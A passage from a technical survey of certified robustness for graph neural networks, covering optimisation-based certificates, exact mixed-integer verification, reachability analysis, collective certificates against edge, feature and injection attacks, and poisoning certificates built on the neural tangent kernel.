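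The weakness against large changes is decisive in federated training, because nothing limits how far a malicious client changes its examples. The server also never sees the examples, so it cannot add noise to them. Only the random sampling remains, applied to clients instead of examples, and voting among random groups already relies on this. The divergence calculation could still improve certificates for noise that the server adds to clipped updates. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* does something similar for private training on one dataset. According to Rose and Oprea, it uses the privacy profile, which gives the smallest $\delta$ for every $\epsilon$, and can combine the profiles of many noisy training steps. A federated version would replace the single pair $(\epsilon,\delta)$ in the formula for $K$ with the whole profile,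 but the server would still have to estimate the vote from repeated training runs.

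## Bounding a graph network's output by optimisation

Voting and smoothing build a new classifier around a base model, and their proofs hold for any base model. A defender who knows a network's weights can instead certify the network itself by calculating the smallest lead the predicted class can have over the other classes under any allowed change.

For a target node, let $f_c(G)$ be the network's score for class $c$ on graph $G$, let $y$ be the predicted class, and let $\mathcal B$ contain every graph the attacker can produce. The worst-case margin over a rival $c$ is

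$$m_c=\min_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B}\left(f_y(\tilde G)-f_c(\tilde G)\right).$$

If $m_c$ is positive for every rival, no allowed change alters the prediction. The exact minimum is often too slow to compute, but a positive lower bound on it proves the same thing. Both certificates are deterministic. An allowed graph with a negative margin is a successful attack. If the lower bound is negative and nobody has found such a graph, whether the node is robust remains unknown. These certificates cover only changes to the input of a trained network. To cover poisoning, the minimisation would have to include training.

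### A worst case by hand

Suppose a node's margin over its only rival is the sum of five contributions: 1 from the node itself and 3, 2, 1 and −1.5 from its four neighbours. The margin is 5.5. An attacker who can delete one edge removes the neighbour that contributes 3, which leaves 2.5. A second deletion leaves 0.5 and a third leaves −0.5, so the node withstands two deletions but not three. Each deletion removes a fixed amount, so the worst pair of edges can be found without trying all six pairs. If the network averages the contributions instead of adding them, the margin keeps the same sign after each deletion, so the radius is still two deletions.

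This shortcut fails with more layers. Deleting an edge then also changes the messages that neighbours pass on, and the ReLU function $\max(0,x)$ between layers makes the effect of one deletion depend on the others. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) shows that the exact problem is NP-complete even for one fixed network, so every known exact method can take exponential time.

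### Relaxing the network for changes to features

Zügner and Günnemann (2019) published the first certificate for graph neural networks in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*. It covers GCNs with binary features and a fixed set of edges. The attacker may flip at most $q$ feature entries of any one node (the local budget) and at most $Q$ entries in total (the global budget). The calculation can ignore nodes too far from the target node to send it a message.

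With fixed edges, message passing is linear and the ReLUs are the main obstacle. The method first computes a lower bound $R$ and an upper bound $S$ on the input $x$ of each ReLU under any allowed change. If both have the same sign, the ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged, which is linear in both cases. Otherwise the method replaces the equation $h=\max(0,x)$ with three inequalities:

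$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge x,\qquad h\le\frac{S}{S-R}\,(x-R).$$

They describe a triangle that contains every possible pair of input and output. If $x$ lies between −1 and 3, for example, the true output at $x=0$ is 0, but the relaxed network may output anything from 0 to 0.75. This freedom can only lower the minimum, so a positive minimum still proves robustness. Zügner and Günnemann also let the features take any value between 0 and 1. They prove that this does not change the minimum, because the relaxed problem always has an optimal solution in which every feature is 0 or 1.

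What remains is a linear program. Every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose feasible solutions all give lower bounds on the original minimum, so a good guess at the dual variables $\Omega$ is enough for a certificate. For a given $\Omega$, the bound has the form

$$C(\Omega)-\sum_{(n,d)\in S_Q}\Delta_{nd}.$$

Here $C(\Omega)$ bounds the margin when the features are unchanged, and $\Delta_{nd}$ is how much flipping entry $d$ of node $n$ can lower the bound. The set $S_Q$ contains the $Q$ most damaging flips, with at most $q$ from any one node. As in the example with four neighbours, one subtracts the largest amounts the budget allows.

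With a standard choice of $\Omega$, computing the bound takes about as long as running the network once per class. The average certified number of flips is only 0.54 lower on Cora-ML and 0.18 lower on CiteSeer than with an optimised $\Omega$. The flips in $S_Q$ also make a promising attack, which one can test on the real network. At every budget tested, the certificates and these attacks together showed at least 70% of the nodes to be either robust or vulnerable.

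### Training with the bound

Most of these answers were unfavourable for networks trained in the usual way. With 12 flips, Zügner and Günnemann found successful attacks on two thirds of the nodes in CiteSeer and a quarter of those in Cora-ML. They therefore added the certificate to the training objective. If $g_c$ is the lower bound on a node's margin over class $c$, the extra penalty is

$$\sum_{c\ne y}\max(0,\,M-g_c).$$

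The penalty vanishes once every bound reaches $M$, so training does not push the network to be more certain than necessary. The paper sets $M$ to 2.2 for labelled nodes, which corresponds to worst-case probabilities of 90% against 10%. For unlabelled nodes it uses 0.41, or 60% against 40%, because their predicted labels may be wrong.

The table compares ordinary training with this method, using $Q=12$ in training and a local budget of 1% of the feature entries. Accuracy is measured on unlabelled nodes.

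| Dataset | Training | Nodes certified against 12 flips | Average certified flips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Ordinary | 17% | 6.8 | 67% |
| CiteSeer | Robust | 76% | 18.5 | 68% |
| Cora-ML | Ordinary | 54% | 16.4 | 83% |
| Cora-ML | Robust | 91% | 35.6 | 83% |
| PubMed | Ordinary | 15% | 5.8 | 86% |
| PubMed | Robust | 63% | 47.6 | 86% |

Robust training greatly increased the number of certified nodes with almost no loss of accuracy. On Cora-ML, the average radius is also larger than with sparsity-aware smoothing, but smoothing needs no local budget. On PubMed, the local budget is only five entries, so 12 flips must involve at least three nodes, and the certificate does not cover an attacker who rewrites a single profile.

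Some certified nodes are misclassified. On Cora-ML, the robust network's accuracy over labelled and unlabelled nodes together was about 85%, so at least 6% of all nodes had a certificate for the wrong label. A classifier that uses only edges and known labels, such as label propagation, is unaffected by any change in features. It would be the natural baseline, but Zügner and Günnemann do not compare against it.

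*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) instead tracks polyhedra enclosing all possible values through the network. Its bounds are also differentiable, so they can be used in training.

### Edge changes in a model based on PageRank

When the attacker changes edges, message passing itself varies. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) avoids much of this difficulty by certifying a model that uses the edges only once. A neural network first scores every node from its own features, and the model then averages these scores with weights from personalised PageRank. The weights for node $t$ come from a random walk that starts at $t$. At each step, the walk follows a random outgoing edge with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise jumps back to $t$. Each node's weight is the share of time the walk spends there.

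Let $r_i$ be the lead of rival $c$ over the predicted class in node $i$'s own scores. The attacker wants to steer the walker towards nodes where $r_i$ is high. If $x_i$ is the total of these leads that a walker at $i$ expects to collect before the next jump, then

$$x_i=r_i+\frac{\alpha}{d_i}\sum_{j\in N(i)}x_j ,$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $d_i$ nodes that $i$ points to. The rival wins at $t$ if $x_t$ is positive. Adding an edge from $i$ to $j$ helps the attacker if $x_j$ is above the average over $N(i)$, and deleting one helps if $x_j$ is below it.

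Policy iteration uses this rule to find the worst graph. It solves the equations for the current graph, selects the most helpful changes at each node up to that node's local budget, and repeats both steps until the selection no longer changes. There are exponentially many possible graphs, but the search takes polynomial time because changes at different nodes do not conflict. Raising $x$ at one node can only raise it at the nodes that lead there. The same graph is therefore the worst for every target node, and one run per pair of classes is enough to check the whole dataset. The answer is exact, so an attack exists for every node that fails the check. With 10,000 edges under the attacker's control, the algorithm needed a few iterations and a few seconds.

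Under a global budget, a change at one node leaves less for the others, and the problem becomes NP-hard. Bojchevski and Günnemann then compute a lower bound with a linear program for each target node and rival class. In the relaxed problem, a change at node $i$ counts as only a fraction of a full change. This fraction is the walker's visits to $i$ divided by the most visits that any allowed graph could produce. The relaxed problem therefore allows at least as many changes as the real one, so the bound is valid, but a node that fails this test may still be robust.

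The local budgets in the experiments favoured the defender. A node with $d$ edges had a budget of $d-11+s$, or zero if that was negative, where $s$ is the strength of the attack. At $s=6$, the attacker could not change any outgoing edge of a node with five or fewer, and the average node in Cora-ML has fewer than three. The attacker also could not change the edges of a spanning tree, which keeps the graph connected and contains roughly a third of the edges in Cora-ML.

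Training with the worst-case margin raised the share of certified nodes by around 13% at the attack strength used in training, and accuracy improved slightly. Lowering $\alpha$ also made the model much more robust, while accuracy fell by at most 0.5%. At $\alpha=0$ the walker never leaves $t$ and the model becomes the graph-free baseline, so part of this robustness comes from using the graph less. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends policy iteration to attacks in which adding an edge and deleting one are weighted differently.

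### Exact answers from mixed-integer programming

GCNs and most other graph networks use the edges in every layer. If edges can change, each message is the product of two unknowns: whether the edge exists and what the neighbour sends. Zügner and Günnemann published a relaxation for edge changes in GCNs in 2020. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* that it covers only deletions. Unlike deletions, additions can bring new nodes within reach of the target, since any node in the graph could become a neighbour.

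Hojny and colleagues compute exact answers with a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. These variables encode whether an edge exists or a ReLU is active. The solver first lets them take fractional values and computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is not positive, it picks a variable, such as one for an edge, and considers the cases with and without that edge separately. It keeps splitting cases until every remaining one has a positive bound or it finds an attack.

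The search is much faster if the solver starts with narrow ranges for the hidden values. A plain calculation ignores the budget and lets every edge be present or absent. In the example with four neighbours, it drops all three helpful neighbours and gives a lower bound of −0.5. Limiting the calculation to the budget of one deletion raises the bound to 2.5. Hojny and colleagues use the budget in this way to bound every hidden value, and can also narrow the ranges during the search as earlier choices use up the budget. In their six-node example, accounting for the budget at the start shrinks the range from [−9, 9] to [−4, 9], and narrowing it during the search shrinks it to [−1, 4].

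On ENZYMES, a set of protein graphs, the first step cut the average time of the open-source solver SCIP from 606 to 231 seconds and increased the number of cases it decided from 5,579 to 5,831, out of 5,915. Narrowing the ranges during the search gave no further improvement overall, though it helped on the hardest robust cases. The commercial solver Gurobi was even faster.

Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, make the program smaller. The number of nodes that can influence a label grows quickly with each layer, so their tool, GNNev, first encodes only the last layer and lets its inputs take any value within precomputed ranges. If no attack is possible even then, the node is robust. Otherwise GNNev adds the layer before and tries again, reusing the solver's earlier results. It also handles networks that take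 the mean or maximum of their neighbours' messages, while earlier exact tools handled only sums.

The table shows results for three-layer networks that add up messages. Sizes for ENZYMES and MUTAG are averages per graph.

| Data | Nodes and edges | Method | Changes allowed | Average time | Cases decided | Robust cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 33 and 124 | Hojny and colleagues, with Gurobi | Added or deleted edges, up to 10% | 75 s | 5,895 of 5,915 | 3,549 |
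| MUTAG | 18 and 40 | Hojny and colleagues, with Gurobi | Added or deleted edges, up to 10% | 60 s | 1,589 of 1,589 | 44 |
| Cora | 2,708 and 5,429 | Liu and colleagues | Up to 10 deleted edges | 8 s | 2,708 of 2,708 | 2,251 |

Fewer than 3% of the MUTAG cases were robust, even though local budgets let the attacker make changes only at nodes with the highest number of edges in the molecule or one fewer. On Cora, 83% of predictions withstood ten deletions and the same share withstood 50, because most papers have so few links nearby that a larger budget gives the attacker nothing more to delete.

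A prediction counts as "robust" in this table if it holds against a single rival class. Hojny and colleagues tested each prediction against only one, and Liu and colleagues did the same when comparing the two methods. This makes no difference on MUTAG, which has two classes, but ENZYMES has six and Cora seven. Solvers also work with rounded numbers, so an answer from one solver is less certain than the word "exact" suggests. SCIP and Gurobi contradicted each other in 85 of 6,000 cases on ENZYMES and 291 of 1,880 on MUTAG, and Hojny and colleagues left these cases out.

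Added edges are still hard to verify in large graphs. GNNev considers only a sampled list of possible new edges for each node, so its certificate does not cover an attacker who can add any edge. Its results for feature changes are more directly useful. On a graph of 11,944 Amazon users, Liu and colleagues checked 1,000 nodes of a fraud detector that averages messages from each node's neighbours. Changing only the recorded username length, within a range of 1 to 10, could change 29.1% of the predictions.

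Lu and colleagues' tool, RobLight, replaces the general solver with a quick calculation that returns "robust", "attack found" or "unknown". If the answer is "unknown", RobLight checks two cases, one with an uncertain edge present and one with it absent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RobLight outperforms GNNev, but RobLight handles only changes to edges and, unlike methods based on mixed-integer programming, cannot produce a proof for another program to check.

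### Tracking every reachable output

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every output the network could produce. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models of power grids, in which nodes are connection points called buses and edges are transmission lines with their own features, such as conductance. The method describes a set of inputs by a central value, several directions of change and linear limits on how far the inputs can move in those directions. Linear steps transform this set exactly, and only the ReLUs require a relaxation. The grid's connections stay fixed.

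The goal is to prove that predicted voltages stay within a safe range when the power values in the input change slightly. Tumlin and colleagues tested 100 cases for each of three standard grids, using only the part of the grid within three steps of each bus.

| Number of buses | Voltages proved safe, 0.1% change | Time per case | Voltages proved safe, 1% change | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
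| 24 | 99.2% | 0.7 s | 82.7% | 5.1 s |
| 39 | 89.7% | 2.5 s | 71.7% | 18.5 s |
| 118 | 91.5% | 2.8 s | 76.8% | 16.9 s |

Also allowing the line features to change by 1% lowered these shares by at most 0.2 percentage points. For the 39-bus grid, the share was still only 89.8% with changes of 0.001%, so the model probably predicts about a tenth of the voltages outside the safe range even without any change.

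Tumlin and colleagues also compared their tool with CORA, an earlier reachability tool, on graph classification. At the smallest change tested, their tool certified 45 of 81 ENZYMES graphs, compared with 37 for CORA, but took 8 seconds per graph, compared with 0.16 for CORA. When the change was four times as large, neither tool certified any graphs.

These guarantees may cover less than the stated budget, which lets each node's features change independently. Tumlin and colleagues describe an input set with one direction of change per feature, shared by all nodes. In such a set, power can rise at every bus or fall at every bus, but it cannot rise at one and fall at another. Covering the full budget would require a separate direction for each feature of each node, which would enlarge the reachable sets and could lower the certified shares. If CORA's input sets did cover independent changes,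 the difference could also explain part of the new tool's lead.

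## Guaranteeing many nodes at once

A certificate for one node guarantees its prediction even on the worst graph an attacker could produce against that node. The worst graph can differ from node to node, but a real attacker has to choose a single graph for all of them. Changing the prediction for one node may require an edge that hinders the attack on another, and changes made in one part of the graph leave less of the attacker's budget of changes for the rest. Counting the nodes with separate certificates therefore gives a valid lower bound on how many predictions hold at once, but it is often far below the true number.

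Let $T$ be the set of nodes, $f_n(G)$ the prediction for node $n$ on graph $G$, and $\mathcal B$ the set of graphs within the attacker's budget. Then

$$\sum_{n\in T}\min_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B}\mathbb 1\big[f_n(\tilde G)=f_n(G)\big]\;\le\;\min_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B}\sum_{n\in T}\mathbb 1\big[f_n(\tilde G)=f_n(G)\big].$$

The attacker may choose a different graph for each node on the left-hand side but must use the same graph for all nodes on the right-hand side. A collective certificate is a lower bound on the right-hand side. It guarantees that at least a certain number of predictions stay the same but does not identify which ones, so anyone who depends on a particular prediction still needs a certificate for that node.

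### Three distant nodes and two changes

Suppose three nodes lie so far apart that no edge change can influence more than one of them. Each node's prediction is certified against one changed edge, and the attacker can change two. Taken separately, the certificates guarantee none of the predictions, because none covers two changes. Taken together, they guarantee that at least two of the three predictions stay the same, because the attacker needs both changes to alter any one. With four changes, at least one prediction stays the same, and the attacker would need at least six to alter all three.

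*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2021) extends this reasoning to whole graphs. The method uses each node's receptive field, the part of the graph that can influence the node's prediction. For a two-layer GCN, this is everything within two steps of the node.

Undoing every change to an attacked graph outside the receptive field of node $n$ leaves the prediction for $n$ the same, because those changes cannot affect it. If the remaining changes fit within the node's certified budget, the prediction is also the same as on the clean graph. A certificate against five changes therefore holds whenever at most five fall inside the receptive field, however many the attacker makes elsewhere.

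For changes to features, let $b_m$ be the number of changes at node $m$ and $r$ the attacker's total budget. Let $\psi_{nm}$ be 1 if node $m$ lies in the receptive field of node $n$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_n$ be the smallest number of changes that the certificate for $n$ does not cover. The attacker's best plan solves

$$\max_{b,\,t}\sum_{n\in T}t_n\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_m\psi_{nm}b_m\ge p_n t_n\ \text{ for every }n,\qquad\sum_m b_m\le r,$$

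where each $b_m$ is a whole number and each $t_n$ is 0 or 1. Setting $t_n=1$ means that enough changes fall inside the receptive field of $n$ to exhaust its certificate. All the other nodes keep their predictions.

The node certificates can come from any method, including sparsity-aware smoothing and the relaxation of Zügner and Günnemann. If the attacker can make several kinds of change, one number per node is not enough, because a node may withstand six deleted words or two deleted edges but not both. In that case, the program uses a list, for each node, of the smallest combinations of changes that its certificate does not cover. Extra constraints can limit the changes at each node or the number of nodes the attacker controls, even if the node certificates ignore such limits. With sparsity-aware smoothing, the exact solution is tight, meaning that no larger number can be proved from the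 vote shares and receptive fields alone.

Finding the exact solution on Cora took up to 64 hours for deleted edges and 94 hours for deleted feature entries, with budgets of at most 12 changes. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore let the variables take fractional values, which gives a linear program. A prediction can then count as half altered, which can only lower the guarantee. Where they could compare the linear program with the exact solution, it lowered the guaranteed share of nodes by at most 4.3%.

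### How much the linear program gains

The table gives the average certified budget for a GCN, computed first by counting separate certificates and then by solving the linear program. Reuters and WebKB are text collections turned into graphs of fewer than 900 nodes each.

| Dataset | Node certificate | Change to features | Separate count | Collective | Time per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
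| CiteSeer | Smoothing | Deleted entries | 7.2 | 351.7 | 0.29 s |
| Reuters | Smoothing | Deleted entries | 6.5 | 265.6 | 0.11 s |
| WebKB | Smoothing | Deleted entries | 8.1 | 309.3 | 0.12 s |
| CiteSeer | Relaxation, at most 21 changes per node | Added entries | 17.1 | 971.4 | 0.39 s |

On PubMed, which is much larger, a certificate took 336 seconds.

These averages make the gain look larger than it is for most nodes. They weight each budget by the share of predictions guaranteed at that budget, so a few predictions that withstand very large budgets can raise the average a lot. If every prediction withstood 10 changes and 1% withstood 1,000, the average would be 242. Comparing the budgets at which a fixed share of predictions is guaranteed is easier to interpret. On Cora-ML, the linear program guaranteed at least half of the predictions against up to 39 deleted feature entries, compared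 with six for the separate count. Against 21 deletions, it guaranteed 76.9% of predictions for an ordinary GCN and 88.3% for a network that gives outlying messages less weight. Limiting the attacker to one deleted edge per node more than doubled the guaranteed share at a total budget of 1,000 deleted edges.

Some of this robustness requires no certificates for single nodes. If a classifier uses only a node's own features, changing 351 entries can alter at most 351 predictions, so at least 83% of predictions stay the same on CiteSeer, which has 2,110 nodes. Gosch and colleagues found such a classifier slightly more accurate than a GCN on that dataset. Schuchardt and colleagues do not include one in their comparison, so it is unclear how much their method guarantees beyond this bound.

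### When receptive fields overlap

The three distant nodes were an ideal case. Suppose instead that 100 nodes have the same hub in their receptive fields and that each withstands one change. Two changes at the hub exceed what any of the 100 separate certificates covers, so the collective certificate guarantees no more nodes than the separate ones do. Dense graphs contain many such overlaps. Each extra layer also extends the receptive fields by one step, and with six layers they cover most or all of CiteSeer. Once every field covers the whole graph, every change counts against every node, and the collective certificate has no advantage over separate ones.

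The linear program can guarantee fewer predictions than the separate count. If the attacker makes only one change at the hub, all 100 predictions are safe, but the relaxed program counts each as half altered and guarantees only 50. An operator can compute both numbers and use the larger one.

Added edges cause the same problem even in shallow networks and sparse graphs, because they can bring any node into any receptive field. The method therefore helps against deleted edges and changed features, but not against added edges.

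### Using less noise where it matters most

Many models use the whole graph to label a node but rely mainly on nearby nodes. In the model based on personalised PageRank, for example, distant nodes usually have very little influence on a label. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) uses this softer kind of locality by adding little noise to the parts of the input most relevant to each prediction and more noise to the rest.

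Suppose the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma_{nd}$ at input entry $d$ for prediction $n$, and the winning label's share is $q_n$. The prediction is safe if

$$\sum_d\frac{(\tilde x_d-x_d)^2}{\sigma_{nd}^2}<\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_n)\right)^2 .$$

At $q_n=0.99$, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in the prediction's own region and 1 elsewhere, the certificate covers changes of length up to 0.58 in that region and up to 2.33 outside it. For two such predictions with different regions, an attacker can reach the limit of one certificate with a change of length 0.58, but needs 0.80 to reach both limits because the change must be divided between the regions. With equal noise everywhere, both certificates would reach their limits at the same length, and a collective certificate would gain nothing.

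The linear program is almost the same as before, but the weights $1/\sigma_{nd}^2$ replace the zeros and ones of the receptive field. Infinite noise outside the receptive field makes the weights there zero, which recovers the earlier method.

On images, the noise grows with distance from the pixels being labelled. On graphs, Schuchardt and colleagues divide the nodes into five clusters and rank the clusters by how many edges join them. When the model classifies a node, the noise deletes fewer feature entries in clusters closely connected to the node's cluster than in the others. Existing certificates for binary data would take time exponential in the number of noise levels. The new method avoids this by using the mean and variance of the model's confidence instead of its votes.

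In tests of the PageRank model on CiteSeer against deleted feature entries, some settings had up to three times the average certified radius of ordinary smoothing and were also more accurate. The highest accuracy was about seven percentage points above ordinary smoothing's best. On Cora-ML, a 20% larger radius came with a drop of 2.8 percentage points in accuracy. Sampling took about 17 minutes, and each linear program took 11 seconds.

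Locality accounts for only part of this gain. On CiteSeer, the new confidence-based certificate beat sparsity-aware smoothing against deletions even with the same noise everywhere. It was much weaker against added entries, and some ordinary smoothed models had larger certified radii for a six-layer GCN.

Each cluster also needs its own noisy copies, so a fixed number of copies gives fewer votes per prediction. As a result, in a test on photographs with 15 regions, ordinary smoothing gave better results at most accuracy levels when it could use the same total number of noisy images.

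### A shared budget for injected nodes

Injected nodes always bring new edges, so fixed receptive fields do not work for them. In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) treat the attacker's links as unknowns in the optimisation problem. They use the noise described earlier, which deletes each edge with probability $p_e$ and each node with probability $p_n$. A message from an injected node gets through a direct link with probability at most $s=(1-p_e)(1-p_n)$, and through a path of two links with probability at most $s^2$. They compute an upper bound on the probability that at least one such message arrives, and count the prediction as lost once this bound reaches half the vote margin.

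At $p_e=0.9$ and $p_n=0.8$, a direct link works at most 2% of the time, so overturning a unanimous vote takes 35 direct links. If the attacker injects 140 nodes with four links each, the 560 links are enough for only 16 targets. Ignoring longer paths, about 84 out of 100 predictions survive. Counting each prediction separately would allow the attacker to use all 560 links against every target.

To include paths of two links, let $X_{jv}$ be 1 if injected node $j$ links to existing node $v$, and $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if injected nodes $i$ and $j$ link to each other. With $A$ as the original adjacency matrix, the numbers of direct links and two-link paths to $v$ are

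$$D_v=\sum_j X_{jv},\qquad S_v=\sum_{j,u}X_{ju}A_{uv}+\sum_{i,j}Y_{ij}X_{jv}.$$

If $c_v$ is the vote margin, the attacker maximises the number of lost predictions $\sum_v m_v$ subject to

$$D_v\log(1-s)+S_v\log(1-s^2)\le m_v\log\left(1-\frac{c_v}{2}\right),$$

with each $m_v$ equal to 0 or 1 and a limit on the links of each injected node. The products $Y_{ij}X_{jv}$ make this a quadratic program, which is NP-hard.

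Lai and colleagues relax the optimization problem in two ways. The standard relaxation replaces each product with a new variable, which adds about two million variables for 140 injected nodes and 100 targets. Their own relaxation uses the fact that only the number of links from node $j$ to other injected nodes matters, not which nodes those links reach. This reduces the number of new variables to 14,000. With 160 injected nodes, the standard relaxation took about 1,000 seconds and their own took less than 90 seconds.

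The table shows what percentage of 100 correctly classified target nodes each method certified. Each injected node could have up to six links on Cora-ML and four on CiteSeer.

| Dataset and noise | Method | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes | 140 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, $p_e=0.7$, $p_n=0.9$ | Separate count | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard relaxation | 92.0 | 76.8 | 45.2 | 17.8 |
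| | Their own relaxation | 92.6 | 83.6 | 68.6 | 56.4 |
| CiteSeer, $p_e=0.9$, $p_n=0.8$ | Separate count | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard relaxation | 97.0 | 92.0 | 82.0 | 73.0 |
| | Their own relaxation | 97.0 | 93.0 | 86.2 | 81.2 |

The separate count is better for 20 injected nodes because of the relaxation. Both methods use the same noisy copies, so computing both adds little work. When Lai and colleagues certified all the test nodes together (more than 1,500), certified accuracy fell only slightly as the number of injected nodes grew, because the attacker's links could reach only a small share of the targets. Solving the problem for 140 injected nodes took less than three minutes.

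However, as in the earlier tests with this kind of noise, the graph contributes almost nothing to these guarantees, because the noise isolates each node in at least 80% of the copies. With somewhat less noise on CiteSeer ($p_e=0.8$, $p_n=0.7$), the certified share at 140 injected nodes fell to 36%. The method also works only for two-layer networks, because longer paths turn the quadratic constraints into polynomials of higher degree.

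### When all predictions share the same models

A poisoning attacker must also make one choice for all predictions, because the model trains only once. Suppose five models vote between two labels on three test inputs. Models 1, 2 and 3 support the winner on the first input, models 3, 4 and 5 on the second, and models 1, 2 and 4 on the third. Each winner leads by three votes to two, so corrupting one of its supporters can overturn the result, and no prediction can be certified on its own. But no model supports all three winners, so an attacker who can corrupt only one model leaves at least one prediction unchanged. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies this idea to models trained on separate parts of a dataset, and it would also work for models trained by separate groups of clients.

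The gain from certifying predictions together may be modest because a corrupted model can affect the prediction for every test input. In one experiment in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022), the collective certificate raised the number of guaranteed predictions from 2,737 to 3,621 out of 10,000 at the smallest poisoning budget tested. At twice that budget, neither the collective certificate nor separate certificates guaranteed any. Calculating exactly how training responds to poisoned labels can produce a much larger gain. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) guaranteed more than 40% of predictions on a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20% of the labels flipped, where separate certificates guaranteed none.

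## Certifying graph models against poisoned features and labels through their training dynamics

Optimisation can certify a trained network because its weights are fixed and only the input varies. Poisoned data also changes the weights, since the defender trains on it. Voting and smoothing avoid this problem by treating training as a black box and assuming the worst about every model the attacker can affect. The methods in this section instead calculate how the attack affects training.

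Let $\mathcal B$ contain every training set the attacker can produce, $\mathcal L(\theta,\tilde D)$ be the training loss of parameters $\theta$ on dataset $\tilde D$, and $m_t$ be the margin of the original label at test node $t$. The certificate needs the solution of

$$\min_{\tilde D\in\mathcal B,\;\theta}\;m_t(\theta,\tilde D)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}\mathcal L(\theta',\tilde D).$$

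If the minimum is positive, no allowed change to the training data alters the prediction. Finding this minimum is a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation appears as a constraint of another. Such problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear. For a neural network, the inner level is far from linear, and the parameters that training reaches depend on their initial values.

### The neural tangent kernel

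The inner problem becomes manageable if the network is extremely wide. When training takes a gradient step on node $j$, the output for node $i$ also changes, roughly in proportion to the inner product of the two nodes' gradients. The neural tangent kernel is the average of this product over random initial parameters:

$$Q_{ij}=\mathbb E_\theta\left[\langle\nabla_\theta f_\theta(G)_i,\;\nabla_\theta f_\theta(G)_j\rangle\right].$$

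In an ordinary network these products change during training. Each parameter has to change less in a wider network, and in the limit of infinite width the kernel stays constant. Training then amounts to fitting a linear model whose features are the gradients, which is a convex problem.

With the soft-margin loss, which penalises every labelled node whose margin is below 1, the infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) with kernel $Q$. An SVM classifies a node by comparing it with the $m$ labelled nodes. For two classes with labels $y_i=\pm1$, it predicts the sign of

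$$p_t=\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}.$$

Each labelled node adds to the score of its own label in proportion to its similarity $Q_{ti}$ to the test node and a weight $\alpha_i$, which training sets between 0 and $C$. The constant $C$ limits the influence of any single node.

For many graph networks the kernel has a closed form. Let $S$ be the normalised adjacency matrix and $X$ the feature matrix. For a GCN with one hidden layer,

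$$Q=S\,(\Sigma\odot\dot E)\,S^\top+S\,E\,S^\top,\qquad \Sigma=SXX^\top S^\top,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and $E$ and $\dot E$ are fixed functions of $\Sigma$ that account for the ReLU. Without the ReLU, $E$ equals $\Sigma$, every entry of $\dot E$ is 1, and the kernel simplifies to $2\,S^2XX^\top(S^\top)^2$. This is twice the similarity between two nodes' features after averaging over their neighbourhoods two times. Rewording one paper therefore also changes the kernel between other papers near it, so an attacker can poison training through nodes that have no label.

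### Replacing training with a set of constraints

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) uses this equivalence to build QPCert, the first certificate for graph networks against poisoned node features. The defender has verified some of the nodes. The attacker can change the features of each other node by at most $\delta$, but cannot change edges or labels.

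QPCert first replaces the network with its SVM, and then replaces the SVM's training with its optimality conditions. For every labelled node $i$ there must be numbers $u_i,v_i\ge0$ such that

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}y_iy_j\alpha_jQ_{ij}=1+u_i-v_i,\qquad u_i\alpha_i=0,\qquad v_i(C-\alpha_i)=0.$$

The left-hand side is the node's margin. If it is above 1, the node gets weight 0. If it is below 1, the node gets the maximum weight $C$, and at exactly 1 any weight in between is possible. Because the training problem is convex, any weights that satisfy these conditions are optimal, so the conditions can replace the inner minimisation without changing the answer.

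Each of the two products on the right is an either-or condition, which a binary variable can encode. This encoding needs upper limits on $u_i$ and $v_i$. Limits that are too low would exclude valid solutions and make the certificate unsound. Safe limits are hard to find in general, but here they follow from bounds on the kernel.

To bound the kernel, QPCert starts from the inner products of the nodes' features. Suppose the attacker can change each of the $d$ feature entries of two unverified nodes by at most $\delta$. Their inner product then changes by at most

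$$\delta\left(\lVert x_i\rVert_1+\lVert x_j\rVert_1\right)+\delta^2d .$$

Inserting these limits into the kernel formula gives a lower bound $Q^L_{ij}$ and an upper bound $Q^U_{ij}$ for every entry. The remaining obstacle is the product $\alpha_jQ_{ij}$ of two unknowns. QPCert replaces it with a new variable $Z_{ij}$ that must satisfy

$$\alpha_jQ^L_{ij}\le Z_{ij}\le\alpha_jQ^U_{ij}.$$

The problem is now linear except that some variables must be 0 or 1, so a mixed-integer programming solver can find the minimum, as in exact verification of trained networks.

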